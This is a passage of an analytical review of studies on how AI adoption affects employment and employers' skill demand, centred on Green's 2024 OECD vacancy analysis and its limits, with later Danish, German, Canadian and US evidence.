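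In contrast, later Danish data links AI adoption to lower employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11% further behind its trend than employment at non-adopters. The gap came from reduced hiring, especially in occupations exposed to AI, and wages did not change. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Small firms often adopt new tools while they are growing fast and then slow down anyway, so some of the gap may be unrelated to AI. The result also does not fit well with the American data, in which large firms are over-represented.

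Bonin and colleagues find that these firms are too small to affect total employment. Employment did fall in Danish industries exposed to AI, but they attribute only about a quarter of that fall to firms adopting AI.

German evidence is similarly mixed. The ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), from an economic research institute in Munich, reports that employment of young entrants is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) also finds no general decline, and describes the effect on younger workers as small but growing. In the ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29% of personnel managers said they were not hiring any entrants, but only 4% of those managers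 gave AI or automation as a reason. A weak job market for young people is therefore not in itself evidence that AI is the cause.

Green's finding on total employment has held up well, even after three years of much faster AI progress than his data covered. His chapter is less helpful for identifying which workers lose out. He mostly compared high-skilled with low-skilled workers, and found that the high-skilled were doing better. A comparison by skill alone would miss graduates, the group that now seems most at risk, because an average for software developers or accountants can look healthy while firms keep their experienced staff and stop hiring graduates.

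## Which skills do employers seek less when AI can do part of the work?

AI can also change what employers ask of the people they still hire. A carmaker might install a system that photographs each vehicle body and flags possible faults. Inspectors who used to measure a random sample by hand would then measure only the flagged bodies. They wouldn't need AI skills for this, but they might need different skills than before.

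In *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, Green (2024) estimated how AI changes demand for such workers' skills. He used online vacancy data from ten countries and removed the few advertisements that asked for AI skills. For Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, he compared 2012–13 with 2021–22. For Austria, Belgium, Czechia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, he started from 2018–19 because he lacked earlier data.

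Employers in these advertisements name over 30,000 different skills, which Green sorted into 16 groups. The management group includes budgeting, project management and general office administration, and the business-process group includes clerical work, sales and customer service. For each group, he then measured the share of vacancies that list at least one of its skills, so an advertisement with one management skill counts as much as one with ten.

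### Skills in highly exposed occupations

Green first compared occupations, counting one as highly exposed if its AI exposure score is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) above the average. About a third of vacancies are in highly exposed occupations, ranging from 31% in Austria to 45% in the United Kingdom. In 2021–22, employers asked for a management skill in 72% of these vacancies and a business-process skill in 67%.

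| Skill group | Share of vacancies in highly exposed occupations, 2021–22 | Rise since the base years, highly exposed occupations | Rise since the base years, least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 72% | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Business processes | 67% | 5.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Emotional | 63% | 8.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Social | 59% | 6.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Digital | 58% | 7.6 points | 8.7 points |
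| Cognitive | 53% | 7.6 points | 9.4 points |
| Languages | 41% | 7.7 points | 2.8 points |

Demand for emotional skills (attitudes such as being a "self-starter"), cognitive skills (including creativity and problem-solving) and digital skills rose by about 8 points in highly exposed occupations. Green writes that these three groups also rose the most in the least exposed occupations, but only by about half as much. But in his annex's figures, all three rose slightly more in the least exposed occupations than in the highly exposed ones. Only social and language skills rose less than half as much there.

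The mistake could lead readers to take the faster rise as a sign that AI was increasing demand for digital skills. But the share of vacancies that listed these skills almost doubled, from 10% to 18%, in jobs that AI barely affects. Green concludes that AI was only one of many possible causes, and the correct figures support that conclusion more strongly than the ones in his text.

### Comparing similar employers

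To separate the effect of AI from the other causes, Green compared establishments that were alike except in their exposure to AI. An establishment in his data is all of one employer's job advertisements in one region, which in the United States is a state, so a supermarket chain's shops in Texas count as one establishment.

He used a shift-share design, which combines each establishment's earlier mix of occupations (the shares) with AI's progress in each occupation (the shifts):

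AI exposure of an establishment = sum over all occupations of (share of its base-year vacancies in the occupation × AI exposure of the occupation)

Suppose 60% of a firm's vacancies were for budget analysts (exposure score 1.50) and 40% were for fitness trainers (−2.11). The firm's exposure would be 0.6 × 1.50 + 0.4 × (−2.11) = 0.056, close to the average occupation's score of zero. Green then rescaled the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation across establishments. He compares a one-unit difference to the gap between a nail salon staffed mainly by manicurists and a law office staffed mainly by legal secretaries and clerks.

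For each skill group, he then estimated this equation:

change in the share of vacancies asking for the skill group = β × AI exposure + controls + error

β is the change associated with one standard deviation more exposure. The controls are the region, the industry and the number of vacancies the establishment posted in the base years, so Green mostly compared, say, a more exposed retailer with a less exposed retailer of similar size in the same region. He ran the calculation separately for each country, giving more weight to larger establishments, and then took a simple average of the ten results.

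The design's main assumptions are that establishments more exposed to AI are more likely to adopt it, that they did not choose their mix of occupations in anticipation of AI's advances, and that those advances are unrelated to anything else that changed their demand for skills. Green argues that a large retailer is unlikely to follow the working papers of AI laboratories. This makes the second assumption believable but doesn't support the third. Highly exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so anything else that changed office work could look like an effect of AI.

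### What changed in exposed establishments

In establishments with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, the change in the share of vacancies asking for a skill was 3.5 points lower for both management and business-process skills, and 3.2 points lower for digital and cognitive skills. The change for management skills was lower in more exposed establishments in all ten countries.

The figure for cognitive skills depends heavily on Austria, where the estimate was 17.5 points. The average for the other nine countries is 1.6 points, and in Canada demand for cognitive skills rose with exposure to AI.

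Within these groups, demand fell mostly for basic skills. It fell by slightly more than 2 points for clerical skills, just under 2 for general administration and management, and just under 1 for computer programming. More surprisingly, demand for originality, which covers creativity and developing new ideas, fell by almost 3 points. Green suggests that AI may already be producing ideas faster than people and at higher average quality. That would be a large claim to base on data that ends in 2022, especially since the originality estimates vary between countries much as the cognitive ones do.

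These falls are relative, so they are compatible with rising demand overall. Across all establishments, the share of vacancies asking for management skills rose by 4.6 points. As a rough guide, an establishment with average exposure would have seen a rise of 4.6 points, and one a standard deviation more exposed would have seen a rise of 1.1 points. By the same arithmetic, demand for management skills would have fallen only in establishments at least 1.3 standard deviations above average exposure. For digital skills, the threshold is about 2.3. Green's statement in the abstract that demand "is beginning to fall" in the most exposed establishments is therefore easy to misread.

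Total vacancies rose by 3% for each standard deviation of exposure, though the increase was statistically significant in only four countries. Vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell by almost 20%, while those in the least exposed occupations rose by over 20%. Green warns that these last two figures may be overstated, because the formula he used can exaggerate changes when an establishment has few or no vacancies. Another formula gave smaller changes in the same directions.

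He thinks the productivity effect may explain the rise in less exposed jobs, such as forklift driving. Demand for production and physical skills rose with exposure, but by less than 1 point and not in every country.

### Was AI the cause?

Green couldn't observe which establishments used AI, so he tested whether more exposed establishments advertised more often for people with AI skills. On average they did, and the link was strongest in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. But Germany and France had two of the three weakest links and two of the three largest falls in demand for management skills. Firms there may have bought AI systems from outside and so had no need to hire specialists. Still, if AI caused the falls, one would expect them to be larger in countries where the link was stronger.

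AI use also seems to have been too rare to explain the fall. In OECD countries with data, only around 7% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2021, according to the OECD, compared with 20% in 2025. Even if one standard deviation more exposure doubled the share of establishments using AI, from 7% to 14%, the additional users could not account for a 3.5-point fall on their own unless each cut the share of its vacancies asking for management skills by 50 percentage points. Larger employers adopt AI more often and count for more in Green's estimates, so the required cut would be smaller. But even if exposure added 20 points to the share using AI, the cut would have to be 17.5 points, which is hard to attribute to the AI of 2021.

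The Covid-19 pandemic could also explain some of the fall, because it came between the base years and the end years in every country and changed office work far more than plastering or hairdressing. Green's controls for industry and region remove some of this effect, but not differences between office and manual jobs within the same industry. If AI had been gradually reducing demand for these skills, demand should have fallen more over nine years than over three. But the average falls for management, business-process and digital skills were slightly larger in the seven countries with the shorter comparison, which starts in 2018–19. This isn't decisive, since the countries differ in other ways and much of the early adoption of AI may have come late in the period.

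Chance could also produce some of the pattern. Green measures exposure from the jobs an establishment advertised in the base years, which may not match the staff it employs. An establishment with equal numbers of analysts and trainers might happen to advertise mostly for analysts in those years, and so count as highly exposed. When its advertisements return to an even split, its demand for office skills will seem to fall and its demand for physical skills to rise, even if its work hasn't changed. Giving more weight to larger establishments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

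Green made several checks that answer other objections:

- Establishments that posted no vacancies in the end years count as having zero demand for every skill. This could distort the results, because a law office that closes loses more demand for office skills than a nail salon does. The results held when Green kept only establishments that advertised in both periods.
- If AI exposure matters, demand should fall mainly in the exposed jobs within each establishment. It did. Management skills fell by 4 points among vacancies in highly exposed occupations and did not fall among those in the least exposed.
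- He ran 3,000 simulations that shuffled AI exposure between occupations, worked out the exposure each establishment would have on average, and subtracted this from its actual exposure. The results barely changed.

The second check is the most useful because it makes a simple change in the mix of jobs a less likely explanation. The third is weaker than it sounds. If the simulations shuffle the scores completely at random, every establishment ends up with about the same average exposure, whatever jobs it advertises, because its vacancy shares add up to one. Subtracting the same number from every establishment's exposure doesn't change how the establishments compare.

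Nearly all the data also predates ChatGPT. Green notes that an exposure index updated to account for language models ranks occupations almost identically, but this can't show that employers had already changed the exposed jobs because of AI. His estimates are good evidence that office-heavy establishments sought office skills less before 2023, but much weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

### Canada as an exception

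Seven weeks after the main paper, the OECD published a companion study, *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada* (Green, 2024), with a subtitle about the growing importance of social skills. Green again found that demand for business, management and digital skills fell in establishments more exposed to AI, but demand for social, language, production and physical skills rose.

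Canada's result is unusual among the country estimates in the main paper. There, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with a rise of 2 points in demand for social skills and 5.6 points in demand for languages. Demand for social skills fell by 3.9 points in France and 2.5 in Germany, and Austria was the only other country where it clearly rose. The subtitle describes Canada fairly, but the Canadian result is not a sound basis for telling workers elsewhere that social skills protect them from AI.

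Later Canadian studies cover somewhat different questions. In *Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain*, Li and Dobbs (2025) used 13 million job advertisements and found no clear sign that AI was splitting demand between high and low skills. According to the Conference Board of Canada's *Canada's Workforce in Transition* (2025), roles that AI is likely to support grew by 2.9% from 2023 to 2024, while roles it competes with grew by 1.6%, the same as the job market as a whole.

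### How the OECD has used the findings

The OECD summarised the main paper in a policy brief, *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs*. There it described the fall as about one fewer vacancy listing these skills at a workplace that posts around 20. That figure is rounded up a little, since 3.5% of 20 is 0.7.

The brief also describes the fall as happening "over the past decade", although the comparison covers only about three years in seven of the ten countries. The fall is relative to less exposed workplaces, but this becomes clear only after the opening summary. A training agency that read just the summary might cut courses in skills that employers were asking for more often.

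More recent OECD publications give these results less attention. *AI and skills*, a brief from 2026, cites Green and Lamby's count of the AI workforce but neither of the 2024 papers. *Skills in the AI Age*, a longer report from July 2026, lists his April paper among its references. The brief relies mostly on surveys in which employers say that digital, managerial and human skills matter at least as much as before. This need not conflict with Green's results, because the management skills that employers sought less in his data were largely routine administration. An employer may need fewer people to maintain budget spreadsheets and still want good managers.

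### What newer vacancy studies show

In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) studied 75 million job advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2018 and 2023, a period that ends a little after the release of ChatGPT. They compared advertisements within the same detailed occupation and used earlier computer science research to isolate AI's progress, so that firms' hiring decisions could not have influenced their measure of exposure to AI.

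For an average year's rise in exposure, demand for AI skills grew by 13.2%, for prediction skills such as sales forecasting by 8.6%, and for data skills by 2.5%. Demand for social skills fell by 2.5%. Demand for judgement, decision-making and leadership on their own did not clearly change, but employers increasingly asked for them together with the technical skills.

The fall in social skills matches Green's estimates for France and Germany but contrasts with his estimate for Canada. The rise in data skills is harder to reconcile with his results. They differ partly because his digital group includes word processing and he left out vacancies that ask for AI skills. But Feimi and colleagues count the database language SQL as a data skill, while Green counts it as computer programming, for which demand fell at the AI-exposed establishments he studied. Employers may want more of these skills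 in analysts' jobs while advertising fewer of those jobs at the establishments that once had the most.

Feimi and colleagues also found that AI caused advertisements in exposed occupations to grow by 9% a year. American data up to June 2025 suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in each of a sample of 9.4 million advertisements. They then used the model to classify each task by whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. This gives each advertisement its own exposure score, whereas Green gives the same score to all advertisements for an occupation.

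Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, as when a firm advertises for fewer copywriters. Another 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, as when a firm still wants a copywriter but now to meet clients more and draft less. The rest came from the two happening together. Green's exposure scores would miss the changes to tasks within jobs.

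Wang and colleagues show where exposure fell, but their method can't establish that AI caused it. Technology firms, for example, could have cut hiring for other reasons. Changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 71% of the decline in exposure among senior jobs, while changes in the tasks themselves played a larger part among junior jobs. People starting their careers may therefore find fewer openings in exposed jobs and different work in the ones that remain.
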